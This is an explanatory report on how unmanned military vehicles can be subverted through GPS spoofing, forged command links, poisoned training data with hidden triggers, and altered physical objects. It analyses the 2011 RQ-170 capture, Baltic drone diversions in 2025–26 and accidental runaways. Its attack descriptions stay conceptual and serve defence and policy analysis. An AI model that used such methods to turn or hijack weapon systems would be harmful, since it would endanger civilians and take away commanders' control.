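# Protecting Autonomous Military Vehicles Against Subversion

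## What subverting an unmanned vehicle means

An unmanned military vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with no crew aboard. A person steers some of these vehicles continuously by radio, while others carry out most of a mission on their own. Armed forces use them to keep watch, haul supplies, clear mines and attack. A vehicle is subverted when it still works but acts against the purposes of the commander authorised to direct it. An enemy may cause this deliberately by deceiving the vehicle or taking over its controls. Subversion can also be inadvertent, caused by a fault, a mistaken command or stray radio interference.

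### The parts of an unmanned vehicle

Suppose a brigade wants to know whether enemy trucks are using a river crossing, and an operator orders a small reconnaissance aircraft to fly there, look and come back. At the control station, which may be a laptop or a shelter full of screens, the operator marks the crossing on a map, and the station converts the mark into coordinates. Even an aircraft that is working properly will fly to the wrong place if the operator's finger slips or if malicious software changes the coordinates after the operator has checked them.

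The order then travels over the command link, a radio connection that also sends video and status reports back. The link may be direct or pass through a relay aircraft or satellite. The vehicle's receiver has to distinguish genuine orders from forged ones, usually with a cryptographic check, though cheap vehicles may lack one.

The aircraft needs to know its own position to reach the crossing. Most aircraft combine satellite navigation (GNSS, such as the American GPS) with inertial sensors, which measure each movement and add the movements up. Inertial sensors use no outside signal that an attacker could forge, but their small errors accumulate and the position estimate drifts. A ground vehicle can also count the turns of its wheels. A submarine cannot receive satellite signals under water, so it relies on inertial sensors and sonar until it surfaces.

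At the crossing, cameras or radar produce raw measurements, and perception software identifies objects in them, such as a truck, a bridge or a person. This software is often a learned component, which engineers train on many examples instead of writing rules for it. Planning software then selects the next action, such as circling for a second look, and the actuators carry it out. On this aircraft, the actuators are the motor and control surfaces; on other vehicles, they may be brakes, a rudder or a weapon release.

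A flight also depends on the suppliers who made the vehicle's chips and wrote its software, and on the technicians who load updates and maps between missions. The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems includes hardware, software and communication protocols in the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can influence the vehicle. A specialist named Broberg told the magazine that the uncrewed aircraft business had produced some of the most insecure and some of the most secure products Broberg's team had ever seen. The industry's average is therefore a poor guide to any one vehicle's security.

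*Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation* (Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner, 2012) divides an autonomous system into perception, decision making and execution, so that testers can tell whether a vehicle that failed misread its surroundings, chose badly from a correct reading, or could not carry out its choice. Many forms of subversion corrupt only perception. An aircraft with a false position fix can fly precisely to the wrong place, and its self-checks may report no fault.

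### What counts as subversion

Two conditions have to hold together. The vehicle still works, and it has stopped serving its commander.

A missile that destroys the aircraft deprives the brigade of it but gives nobody else the use of it. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. If a jammer cuts the command link and the aircraft turns for home, as its designers planned, the enemy has ended the mission without redirecting it. Eavesdropping doesn't change the vehicle's behaviour. An enemy who intercepts the video learns which crossing interests the brigade, but the patrol continues. An engine that seizes in flight is an ordinary breakdown.

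Spoofing, by contrast, is a standard way to subvert a vehicle. The attacker sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. An aircraft with a spoofed position could photograph the wrong crossing, some kilometres away, and send back pictures showing no trucks, and the brigade might act on them.

Some cases are harder to classify than these examples. Jamming that blocks satellite navigation can leave an aircraft flying on inertial sensors until it drifts over a border. If the jammer meant only to block its navigation, the subversion is inadvertent, even though an enemy caused it. An aircraft that lands because it has lost its link has merely stopped. But if it lands beside enemy troops because a forged signal matched the coordinates of its home base, the enemy has subverted it and now holds it intact.

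The remedies for subversion have little in common with those for other failures. Spare aircraft make up for shoot-downs, a second radio helps against jamming, encrypted video defeats most eavesdroppers, and maintenance prevents breakdowns. A force could do all of this and still field vehicles that an enemy can subvert. A commander also learns of a crash fairly soon, but a subverted vehicle's reports may look normal for the whole mission.

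### Maschmeyer's three avenues

*Subverting Skynet* (2022), a paper by the security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer for the 14th International Conference on Cyber Conflict, hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, gives a general account of how lethal autonomous weapons can be subverted. Like any computer system, such a weapon behaves according to logical rules and routines, which inevitably contain flaws. An adversary who finds a flaw can exploit it to make the weapon behave in ways its makers did not expect, and so degrade it, disable it or turn it against them. Maschmeyer counts all three outcomes as subversion. A narrower definition, which groups disabling with jamming and breakdown instead, is more useful to the person in charge of a vehicle, because a disabled vehicle and a hostile one call for different precautions.

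Maschmeyer identifies three ways to subvert an autonomous weapon. The first is to manipulate the algorithm during design. A programmer paid by an enemy might add a rule that makes the weapon ignore any truck with a certain marking. The second is data poisoning, or corrupting the examples used to train a learned component. The code is unchanged, but the trained component misbehaves, perhaps only when a chosen trigger appears. The third is to manipulate the physical objects the weapon responds to.

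In a civilian experiment that illustrates this last method, researchers at four American universities altered a road sign so that machine vision misread it. Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* describes the experiment. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* (2018), a legal analysis with some of the same authors, reports that the classifier took a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and discusses whether hacking law covers such a trick. Such an attack doesn't require breaking into a computer, so a defender who searched the vehicle's network for intruders would find none. A military sensor that combines radar with infrared may be harder to fool this way, though.

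Maschmeyer's reasoning shows that subversion is possible, but not that it is likely. A flaw helps an enemy only if the enemy can find it, reach it and trigger it at a useful moment. Tampering with the design requires access to a developer, perhaps years before a war. Poisoning requires some influence over the training data, and the effect has to survive later retraining. Altering objects in the vehicle's surroundings requires no access to the vehicle itself, but the enemy must know, or guess well, what mistakes the vehicle's perception software makes.

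Maschmeyer judged in 2022 that no technical fixes were available, which left two strategic ones: counterintelligence against would-be subverters, and a force in which humans remain strong enough to defeat any weapons that go rogue. Both reduce the military value of the weapons, and he concludes that the difficulties of deploying them outweigh the opportunities for now. This conclusion depends heavily on the premise that technical fixes are unavailable. Even a partial fix that limited what a subverted weapon could do would weaken the case for holding such weapons back.

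The list of three avenues omits several ways to subvert a whole vehicle. An enemy can steer an aircraft with spoofed satellite signals even if the algorithm is sound, the training data is clean and every object on the ground is genuine. An enemy can also forge orders on the command link or break into the computer that runs the software. The digital rights group EFF (2018) warned about such break-ins. It noted that learned systems "can be easily fooled or subverted", and added that attackers had the advantage in computer security generally, so military AI would be running on insecure platforms. Malicious updates to a finished vehicle and tampering with a captured one also fall outside the design stage that Maschmeyer describes.

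These omissions make sense in a paper about what is unique to autonomous weapons, but they matter a good deal for the vehicles that forces own today. Cummings (2026), writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems still consists of hand-written rules, although developers are making significant efforts to add learned components. Data poisoning cannot affect a vehicle that has no learned component, but such a vehicle may depend entirely on a radio link and a satellite receiver.

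### Intent and accident

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *AI and International Security* (2023) distinguishes safety risks, which come from the inherent weaknesses of AI systems, from security risks, which come from intentional attacks. Inadvertent subversion is a safety risk and hostile takeover is a security risk, but the vehicle's behaviour often does not reveal which has happened.

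An aircraft can end up twenty kilometres off its route for several reasons. An enemy may have spoofed its receiver. A friendly unit may have been jamming satellite navigation to protect a depot, unaware that the aircraft was near. An operator may have swapped two digits, or an antenna may have worked loose. The radar track could be identical in all four cases, and the people under the aircraft face the same danger. The Ukrainian drones diverted into NATO states are a recent example of an outcome that observers can see before they can explain it.

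Some safeguards work whether the cause is an attack or an accident. An onboard rule that forbids weapon release outside a set area still works when a spoofer or a loose antenna gives the vehicle a false position, provided the rule does not rely on that position. Other safeguards address only one kind of cause. A cryptographic check, for example, rejects an impostor's order but accepts a mistaken order from an authorised operator.

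Intent also affects how risk is estimated. Engineers can measure accident rates over many hours of operation, and a component that fails once in ten thousand hours will probably keep failing at that rate. An enemy looks for the conditions that make the component fail, then creates them on the day of an attack, against every vehicle of the type at once. A good accident record is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle will resist subversion. Accidents and subversion are still related, since most of the flaws that an enemy might exploit began as honest mistakes.

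### What autonomy changes

Autonomy is a vehicle's ability to choose its own actions based on what it senses, without a person directing each one. Roske and colleagues distinguish it from automation. An automated system, such as an elevator, makes prescribed decisions in conditions its designers understood beforehand, while an autonomous one makes adaptive decisions in conditions nobody could predict.

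A remotely piloted aircraft depends on its command link throughout the flight. An attacker who can forge traffic on the link can fly the aircraft, and jamming the link leaves the aircraft to follow its fallback routine. But a pilot is watching the video and might notice that something is wrong, for example if a river expected on the left appears on the right.

An autonomous vehicle can run for hours in radio silence, which gives an attacker far fewer opportunities to send it forged signals. It relies instead on its sensors, stored map and planning software, and there may be nobody to notice a hazard they miss, such as a river. A vehicle that isn't receiving radio signals also can't be ordered to stop. Underwater vehicles have always had this limitation because radio barely penetrates seawater.

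A more autonomous vehicle may still depend on outside signals. An aircraft that flies a stored route by GPS needs no pilot or command link, but a spoofer can still lead it off course. A 2010 US military planning effort expected aircraft to depend on GPS and inertial sensors for waypoint navigation at first, and to navigate without GPS only later. UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2017) concludes that autonomy worsens weaknesses that conventional weapons already have and adds new ones. That seems right as a general warning, but it is too broad for a particular vehicle. The benefits of removing the command link may outweigh the risks for a minehunting submarine but not for an armed aircraft over a city.

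### How US testers came to the question

American testers came to the problem while working out how to test machines that make their own decisions, and hostile control was at first a small part of that work. In July 2008 Georgia Tech (2008) announced a contract to help the Office of the Secretary of Defense develop a "roadmap" for testing unmanned and autonomous systems. The need was pressing because the Pentagon was buying quickly. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Valerdi and colleagues, 2010) cites a rise in the budget for unmanned vehicles from $3.9 billion to $5.4 billion in two fiscal years, and describes the prevailing approach to testing as more than forty years old.

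The same paper records a workshop at Fort Hood, Texas, in August 2009, a month before the date on the draft roadmap. Developers and testers from the services named their main difficulties, and the researchers grouped the answers into fourteen challenges. These included unintended behaviour, safety safeguards, operation with communications off, inexperienced testers and too much data. None of the fourteen mentions an enemy taking control of the vehicle. The participants may have considered that a matter for security specialists, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

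Thomas Tenorio, a test specialist at White Sands Missile Range, summarised the unfinished roadmap in June 2010 and warned that it was not official policy. He called it a "discovery framework" and said it did not rest on clearly understood methods for testing autonomy. Several of its items are relevant to containing a misdirected vehicle: emergency stops, fail-safes, protection against tampering, and tests of how a vehicle responds when its communications break up. The roadmap also adopted a wider Pentagon plan's goal of "protected positive control" of unmanned systems and their weapons, which is close to the concern with subversion.

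Signe Redfield, a roboticist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, addresses security more directly in *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, a set of slides from 2019. The slides look back on 26 research challenges in verification, the work of establishing that a system has the properties it should have. Researchers had identified these challenges in 2014, and new ones were arriving faster than anyone solved the old ones. Redfield observed that robot designers typically put security near the bottom of their needs, "well below 'does it work'", while for the Department of Defense it was critical. The slides don't use the word "subversion", but several of their open questions apply to it. These include how to integrate performance, safety and security, how to verify systems that use deep learning, and how much evidence is enough. Another is whether anyone can prove, without repeating the whole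 verification, that a software patch has added no new ways to fail.

Deliberate exploitation of a weapon's AI took longer to get attention. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini wrote in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022) that until recently hardly anyone had considered it a serious possibility. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far armed forces have progressed since then because, as Cummings notes, they do not readily share their problems with AI on the battlefield.

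## What the record shows about hostile takeover

Enemies have sent working military vehicles off course. The clearest recent evidence comes from the Baltic region, where Ukrainian attack drones bound for targets in Russia have repeatedly come down in friendly countries. It is far less certain that an enemy has ever chosen where such a vehicle would end up. Iran says it did this to an American aircraft in 2011, and Ukraine says Russia is doing it to Ukrainian drones now, but neither country has published the data needed to verify its claim.

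### How to grade an incident

News reports often conflate three claims. The weakest is that a vehicle that was still working did something its commander had not ordered. A stronger claim is that an enemy caused this. The strongest is that the enemy also chose the result, rather than only throwing the vehicle off course.

Wreckage found in the wrong country is normally enough to show that a vehicle went off course. To show that an enemy caused this, investigators need evidence such as a recording of hostile signals along the route or the vehicle's own navigation log. To show that the enemy chose the result, they also have to rule out chance. A single drone landing on an oil depot proves little, but it would be strong evidence if ten drones veered towards the same depot on nights with different winds.

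The difference between throwing drones off course and steering them matters to a defender because it indicates how skilled the enemy is. Throwing drones off course takes little more than strong transmitters near their route. Steering one to a chosen spot requires tracking it, knowing how its software weighs satellite signals against its other instruments, and keeping up the deception until it arrives. An enemy who only scatters drones subverts them inadvertently, but their owner still loses control of armed aircraft.

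Graded this way, the best-known cases come out as follows.

| Case | The vehicle misbehaved | An enemy caused it | The enemy chose the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American RQ-170 in Iran, December 2011 | Yes | Disputed | Iran says so; unproven |
| Attack drone in a field in Estonia, August 2025 | Yes | Suspected, but a criminal inquiry could not establish it | No evidence |
| Drones at the Rēzekne oil depot, Latvia, 7 May 2026 | Yes | Probable | Ukraine says so; unproven |
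| Drone that a NATO jet shot down over Estonia, 19 May 2026 | Yes | Probable | Estonia's foreign minister says so; unproven |
| Russian drone over Lithuania, September 2026 | Yes | Probable, with Ukraine as the enemy | No evidence |
| Drone crash in Pasvalys district, Lithuania, 18 October 2026 | Yes | Possible | Unproven |

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

Ukraine has been using drones to attack Russia's Baltic ports, which handle nearly 40% of Russia's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The drones fly north along the borders of Latvia and Estonia, so one that strays slightly off course can enter NATO airspace. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies them close to the border because Russia won't want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied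 this and said Ukraine picks routes that minimise the danger to its allies.

The first foreign drone found on Estonian soil came down in a field in Tartu County on 24 August 2025. Two days later Margo Palloson, head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, told reporters there was reason to believe that Russia had diverted a Ukrainian drone by jamming and other electronic means (LRT, 2025). ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified* describes the outcome of the service's investigation, which lasted about four months. Investigators found explosive residue on the debris and collected residents' recordings of the flight. They concluded that the drone was probably Ukrainian and had probably entered Latvia from Russian airspace before reaching Estonia. They found no sign that anyone had aimed it at Estonia, and could not establish its exact route or whose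 actions had brought it there. Prosecutors closed the case in December because any further evidence would have had to come from Russia, which was not cooperating.

The team had wreckage, witnesses and months to work, but could not confirm what its own chief had suggested within two days. This is a reason for caution about the many later cases in which officials named a cause within hours. In one, Latvian authorities blamed Russian electronic warfare for a drone over the Balvi region, while DW reported that the drone's origin was still unclear.

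The incidents became more frequent in March 2026. In *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) of Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies report that a drone, probably meant for the oil terminal at Primorsk, crashed in southern Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply. They thought Russian electronic warfare was the likely cause in each case.

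The most damaging incident came on 7 May. Radar picked up drones entering Latvia from Russia, two of which crashed while a third left the country, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from Russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). At an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, firefighters found four damaged storage tanks, all empty, and put out a small fire. Nobody was hurt. The ministry immediately blamed Russia. It said that Russian electronic warfare "can alter" the paths of Ukrainian drones, but that it could not yet confirm whose drones these were.

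Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and accused Russia of deliberately diverting them. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called this the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow was using the tactic. Sybiha's statement is strong evidence that the drones were Ukrainian, since Ukraine had no reason to claim a strike on a friend, but weak evidence of Russian intent, because a government whose weapons have just hit an ally has every reason to blame the enemy. Latvia's prime minister forced out the defence minister over the incident and then had to resign as well.

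Modris Kairišs, the Latvian officer who heads the armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, offered a different explanation for why the drones hit oil tanks. He noted that both had struck the same point. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit oil depot* (2026) reports his suggestion that their software had been searching for the kind of target it was programmed to find, and that the Latvian tanks looked like Russian ones. Nobody has confirmed this. If Kairišs is right, Russian interference may have brought the drones to Latvia, but Ukrainian software picked the target. The strike would then have looked deliberate although neither side had selected that depot.

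On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over central Estonia with a single missile. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes the drone as probably Ukrainian and reports that it came from Russian airspace at a time of heavy Russian jamming and spoofing. The interference probably diverted the drone, but that doesn't show what the Russian operators were trying to achieve.

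The incursions have continued. On 8 June, NATO fighters shot down an unidentified drone over Latvia, the first shot down over that country (Zavadska, *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Drone Over Latvia Amid Air Alert*, 2026). They shot down another in August, during a Ukrainian attack on Russia's Leningrad region (Euromaidan Press, *NATO fighter, one drone, one district*, 2026). On 18 October, a drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car without hurting the person inside. On the night of 10–11 November, at least four drones entered the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes, and NATO scrambled jets again (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

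### Did Russia steer them or scatter them?

Several officials say outright that Russia steers the drones. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said so on 22 May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is "directing" Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). Sybiha has said that Ukraine has intelligence showing that Russia does this. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes the same finding to Lithuania and describes transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic coast, that feed drones false coordinates.

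That account relies on figures from Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator. He counted 36 spoofing antennas in late May 2026, up from three in early 2025, and put their reach at up to 450 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). Russia denies interfering with signals. The twelvefold increase suggests a serious effort, and Ukraine had not attacked Kaliningrad by the end of May, so the new antennas were not simply a response to raids on the exclave. But the count is better evidence of what Russia can do than of why it does it. Russia could have installed the antennas to protect Kaliningrad against future raids, to disrupt flights further east, or to harass its neighbours.

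Those antennas cannot account for all the interference either, because the port of Ust-Luga is more than 500 kilometres from Kaliningrad, beyond the reach that Kuliesius gave. Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology whom ComplexDiscovery cites, described a separate network of small jammers around Russian strategic sites, each covering a radius of about 25 kilometres. They are obviously meant to stop drones from hitting the sites. A drone that loses its position near a port may fly on in the wrong direction, which on this coast can easily take it into Estonia.

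*Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a BBC analysis reposted by BB.LV, includes remarks by Marek Kohv, a security analyst at an Estonian research centre. Kohv pointed out that some of the drones had come down in random places, which suggests that Russia was not choosing where they landed. He thought that Russia mainly jams satellite signals, and that taking control of a drone would be more complicated and leave very little time. The analysis also notes that a British newspaper reported a steering transmitter in Kaliningrad without providing signal recordings, flight paths or an examination of debris.

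Drones also stray in directions that have no propaganda value for either side. TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia after Russian GPS jamming* (2025) reported that on the morning the first drone crashed in Estonia, border guards tracked another that came down on the Russian side of Lake Peipus. On 1 September 2026, one drone turned towards the Estonian border city of Narva and then veered back into Russia, while another crossed the border further south. Drones that stray east into empty Russian forest probably go unreported, so most publicly known cases are drones that went west.

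In September, NATO jets shot down a Russian drone over Lithuania. Lithuania's president said that Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently diverted it, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). Ukraine had nothing to gain from sending a Russian attack drone into a country that supports Ukraine. Defensive interference can presumably divert Ukrainian drones by accident too.

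Russia benefits from the diversions. It has accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace, and DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) traces how it has spread this accusation. The propaganda value gives Russia a motive to divert drones, but it would have the same motive to exploit accidents, so propaganda after a crash is poor evidence that Russia planned it.

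Ukraine's statements that Russia diverted its drones have varied in confidence. After two drones crashed in Finland in March, DW reported that Ukraine's foreign ministry called Russian interference the "most likely cause". The next day Foreign Minister Sybiha spoke of deliberate action "with certainty", according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv accuses Russia of redirecting drones into Finland and Baltics* (2026). In May he said that investigations had proved it, according to Ukrinform's *Drone incidents in Latvia caused by Russian EW, Ukraine's FM Sybiha says*. Later that month, however, a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an investigation into how Russia was diverting the drones was still under way. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reports that after the October crash the foreign ministry said only that Russian systems "may" have been responsible.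 Ukraine may hold good intelligence that it can't publish, but its public position hasn't grown firmer as evidence accumulated.

Scattering is therefore the better explanation for most of the incidents. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, largely agrees, calling claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated". It notes that only a small number of the hundreds of drones sent towards north-western Russia have strayed into these countries.

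The Lithuanian cases fit this explanation least well. The drone that fell in southern Lithuania in March was about 350 kilometres from the nearest part of Russia's Pskov region, which is a long way to drift after being jammed near a port. The October drone entered from the direction of Poland. Spoofing from Kaliningrad could account for such detours, and so could navigation error accumulated over hours. It's also possible that Russia knows its interference pushes some drones west and is content to let it happen, which would be reckless but would not amount to deliberately sending them there.

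Flight logs could distinguish between these possibilities. If logs from several recovered drones showed the same smooth shift in reported position, and that shift turned each drone over the border, they would be strong evidence of deliberate steering, provided that a turn in another direction would have protected the port just as well. A sudden loss of satellite signal followed by slow drift would suggest ordinary jamming.

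### The aircraft that Iran captured

The usual example of a hostile takeover dates from early December 2011, when Iran announced that it had an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance aircraft, and showed it on television looking largely intact. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft near the city of Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside the country, and landed it with little damage.

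An Iranian engineer later gave *The Christian Science Monitor* a more detailed version. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists first jammed the aircraft's control signals from satellites and from the ground, so that it fell back on its autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran, where its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. If this account is true, the incident meets all three conditions, since Iran would have chosen the landing place and obtained the aircraft as a result.

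American officials gave a different and not very consistent account. They first said that operators had lost control of an aircraft flying over western Afghanistan. President Obama later acknowledged that the aircraft was American and asked for its return. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said there was no indication that hostile fire had brought it down, which does not rule out hostile signals. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said that the aircraft had a problem and landed where it was not supposed to, which would mean that it malfunctioned and Iran got it by luck.

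Both sides of the argument have cited the aircraft's condition. Dan Goure of the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, thought that it was too intact to have had an engine or navigation failure, and that the cause was therefore either an electronic attack or a glitch in the command-and-control system. But some American officials said that it had broken into three pieces on impact and that Iran had reassembled it for the cameras, painting over the damage. An aircraft that lost its link and glided into flat desert might look much the same after repair.

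The most useful technical objection came from American aeronautical engineers, who said the RQ-170 navigated primarily by an inertial system, not GPS. This weakens the engineer's account considerably, because false satellite positions alone would not have turned the aircraft around. It does not quite refute the account, because many inertial systems accept periodic satellite corrections to keep their errors from growing. An attacker who can corrupt those corrections may be able to gradually shift the position estimate. There is no public information on whether the RQ-170 accepted such corrections or how it checked them.

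A controlled landing would have been even harder than a diversion, because the autopilot would have needed flat ground at about the height of its intended runway. Still, one American source familiar with the system conceded that Iran could have interrupted the data link and brought the aircraft to a soft landing. Reports also described a keystroke-logging virus at an American drone command centre two months earlier, but nobody has shown a connection.

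Both governments had reasons to distort their accounts. Iran wanted to look capable of defeating American technology, and a lucky crash would have done much less to show that. The United States was flying similar aircraft elsewhere and would have been reluctant to confirm that a method worked against them. Later Iranian releases, including copies of the airframe and footage said to come from the aircraft's memory, are evidence that Iran had the aircraft, but they do not show how it came down. The case is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than people often take it to be.

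### Vehicles on land and at sea

Nearly all the public evidence concerns aircraft. Livingstone reports that Russian spoofing has pushed Ukrainian interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, into NATO airspace. No comparably documented case exists of an enemy taking control of or deceiving a ground robot or boat in service.

The best-known seizures of unmanned vehicles at sea needed no deception, because the captors could pick the vehicles up or tow them. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew lifted an American underwater glider out of the South China Sea, and in 2022 Iranian vessels seized American unmanned sailing craft in the Gulf and the Red Sea, then released them. None of these vehicles was turned against anyone. An enemy has little reason to subvert a slow, unarmed boat far from its owners, because the boat is easy to steal.

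The lack of cases on land is probably partly because armies lose far fewer ground robots than drones. A robot that stops or wanders near the front line also attracts less attention than a drone that sets off air-raid sirens in a neighbouring country. Ground robots may not need satellite navigation to follow a road, either. Operational experience therefore gives little guide to how well ground vehicles would resist takeover.

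### How the sceptics see it

Even if everything above is true, takeover may be a minor problem, because most drones that fail to reach their targets fall to gunfire, missiles or jamming. When Ukraine attacked the Leningrad region on 1 September, Russian air defences reportedly intercepted 38 drones (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). That count does not separate losses by cause, and there is no reliable public figure for how losses divide between gunfire, jamming and takeover. Still, there would have to be a very large hidden number of takeovers for takeover to rank above the other causes.

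There are good technical reasons for this order. According to the analysis BB.LV carried, many long-range drones fly a stored route and have no link to an operator, so an enemy has no command signal to hijack. Drones that take orders by radio generally use encrypted signals and change frequency constantly. A drone that relies on its own gyroscopes and only occasionally checks satellite signals can detect when the two disagree badly and ignore the satellite signals until the two agree again. An enemy who has located a drone precisely enough to attack its electronics can usually shoot it down, which is easier and more certain.

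Lennart Maschmeyer, who warns in *Subverting Skynet* that autonomous weapons can be turned against their makers, also gave the sceptics their best theoretical argument. His "subversive trilemma", developed for cyber operations, holds that attackers face a trade-off between speed (how quickly an operation can produce its effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how far they can determine the outcome and avoid surprises). Attackers work through a system that someone else built and runs, and they need time to learn it well enough to control it. If they hurry, they make mistakes, and an effect large enough to matter is more likely to spread in unplanned ways or alert the victim.

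The trilemma fits the two main cases rather well. Regional spoofing acts fast and reaches every receiver within hundreds of kilometres, but its users have little control over where any one drone goes. In Iran's account of the RQ-170 capture, by contrast, Iran brought a single aircraft down where it wanted, presumably after long preparation. On this reasoning, an enemy could perhaps steer one valuable aircraft after years of study, but should not expect to redirect a whole fleet during a battle.

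That is a sound argument against expecting enemies to command stolen drone armies. It is less reassuring for someone responsible for a vehicle, because an enemy can do serious harm without controlling it. Diversion can be worse than losing a drone, since a diverted drone may still carry a live warhead over a town. The drones at Rēzekne hit an ally's oil depot, whether or not anyone in Russia chose it as the target. Stray drones have since closed an airport, sent a parliament into its shelter, and led a NATO jet to fire the Baltic mission's first missile in defence of the alliance. Only a small share of the flights caused these incidents.

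The technical defences also work better against some attacks than others. Encrypting the command link keeps out forged orders, but it doesn't protect a drone that has no link and takes its position from a false satellite signal. Checking satellite positions against gyroscope readings catches a sudden jump of several hundred kilometres more easily than a gradual shift. The trilemma describes a constraint on attackers, and that constraint can change. If thousands of vehicles run identical software, what an enemy learns from two years of studying one vehicle applies to all of them, so the slow preparation may produce a large effect. No public incident shows this happening to vehicles, so for now it is a concern about future fleets.

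### What secrecy hides

Some takeovers may never have become public. An attacker with a reliable method will want to keep it secret, since the victim would fix the flaw on learning of it. The victim also has reason to blame the loss on jamming or bad weather. Owners may not know that a vehicle was taken over, because a drone that vanishes over enemy territory leaves them nothing to examine, and a captured aircraft can look identical to a crashed one from the control station.

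Counts of drone incidents are incomplete even on friendly territory. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers January 2025 to May 2026 and says its total is probably too low, because authorities did not always specify how many aircraft had crossed. Estonia's military reported that no drones had come down on its territory on 3 June 2026. A week later the authorities learned of one carrying explosives, and Kyiv Independent's *Drone carrying explosives found in Estonia after Ukrainian strike on Russia* reports that they delayed announcing it because of a large exercise.

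Secrecy also lets governments claim more than they know. Iran has never had to show how it captured the RQ-170, and Ukraine can cite intelligence that outsiders can't inspect. A government can blame Russian electronic warfare when a drone strays because of a badly made gyroscope, and hardly anyone can check the claim. According to the BBC analysis, long-range drones often go off course because of weather, design flaws and manufacturing defects, and long flights with many turns make the errors worse. More launches would therefore produce more strays even without Russian interference, so the rise in incidents during 2026 doesn't prove that Russia is getting better at diverting drones.

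These distortions bias the record in opposite directions, and nothing public shows which is larger. A force can at least keep better records of its own vehicles. ComplexDiscovery concludes from the closed Estonian case that when a force can't get the other side's records, its own telemetry, preserved immediately and in full, may be the only evidence it will ever have. For an unmanned vehicle, that means storing what the satellite receiver reported alongside what the inertial sensors measured, in memory that survives a crash, and transmitting some of it during the flight in case the vehicle doesn't return.

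## What the record shows about accidental loss of control

Operators have been losing control of unmanned vehicles without enemy interference since at least 1956. The causes are mostly mundane, such as a software fault, a stray command, a failed radio or jamming by friendly troops. How often this happens is much harder to establish, because armed forces generally classify accidents by damage and injury, not by whether the operators were still in control.

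Accident counts do not reliably measure loss of control. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that a crew remotely flew a Reaper without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing. Any count of accidents would include that aircraft, although its crew never lost control of it. The same count might well leave out a helicopter that strayed towards Washington and then landed safely.

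That helicopter was a US Navy Fire Scout, and the fleet had flown a little over 1,000 hours when it strayed in 2010. This gives a crude estimate of about one such event per 1,000 flight hours. With only one event, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one per 180 hours to one per 40,000, which is too wide to plan with. The estimate is probably also too high, since nobody would have calculated it if the helicopter had not strayed.

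### Two runaway aircraft

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Hellcat, a wartime fighter converted to fly by radio control, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. It was to be a target in a missile test over the Pacific. *The Battle of Palmdale*, by the X-Hunters, the team that later found the wreck, gives a detailed account. The Hellcat took off at 11:34, and the controllers soon realised that it was not responding to their signals. It turned south-east and climbed towards Los Angeles instead of continuing out to sea.

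Two Air Force interceptors tried to shoot down the Hellcat. Each carried 104 unguided rockets, no cannon, and an automatic aiming system. A design fault stopped that system from firing in a turn, and the Hellcat was turning almost constantly. The crews switched to manual firing, but ground staff had removed the gun sights a month earlier. All 208 rockets missed. They started brush fires across some 600 acres, which took 500 firefighters two days to control, and fragments tore through houses in Palmdale. Nobody was hurt. The rockets did far more damage than the Hellcat, which eventually ran out of fuel, cut some power lines and crashed in empty desert.

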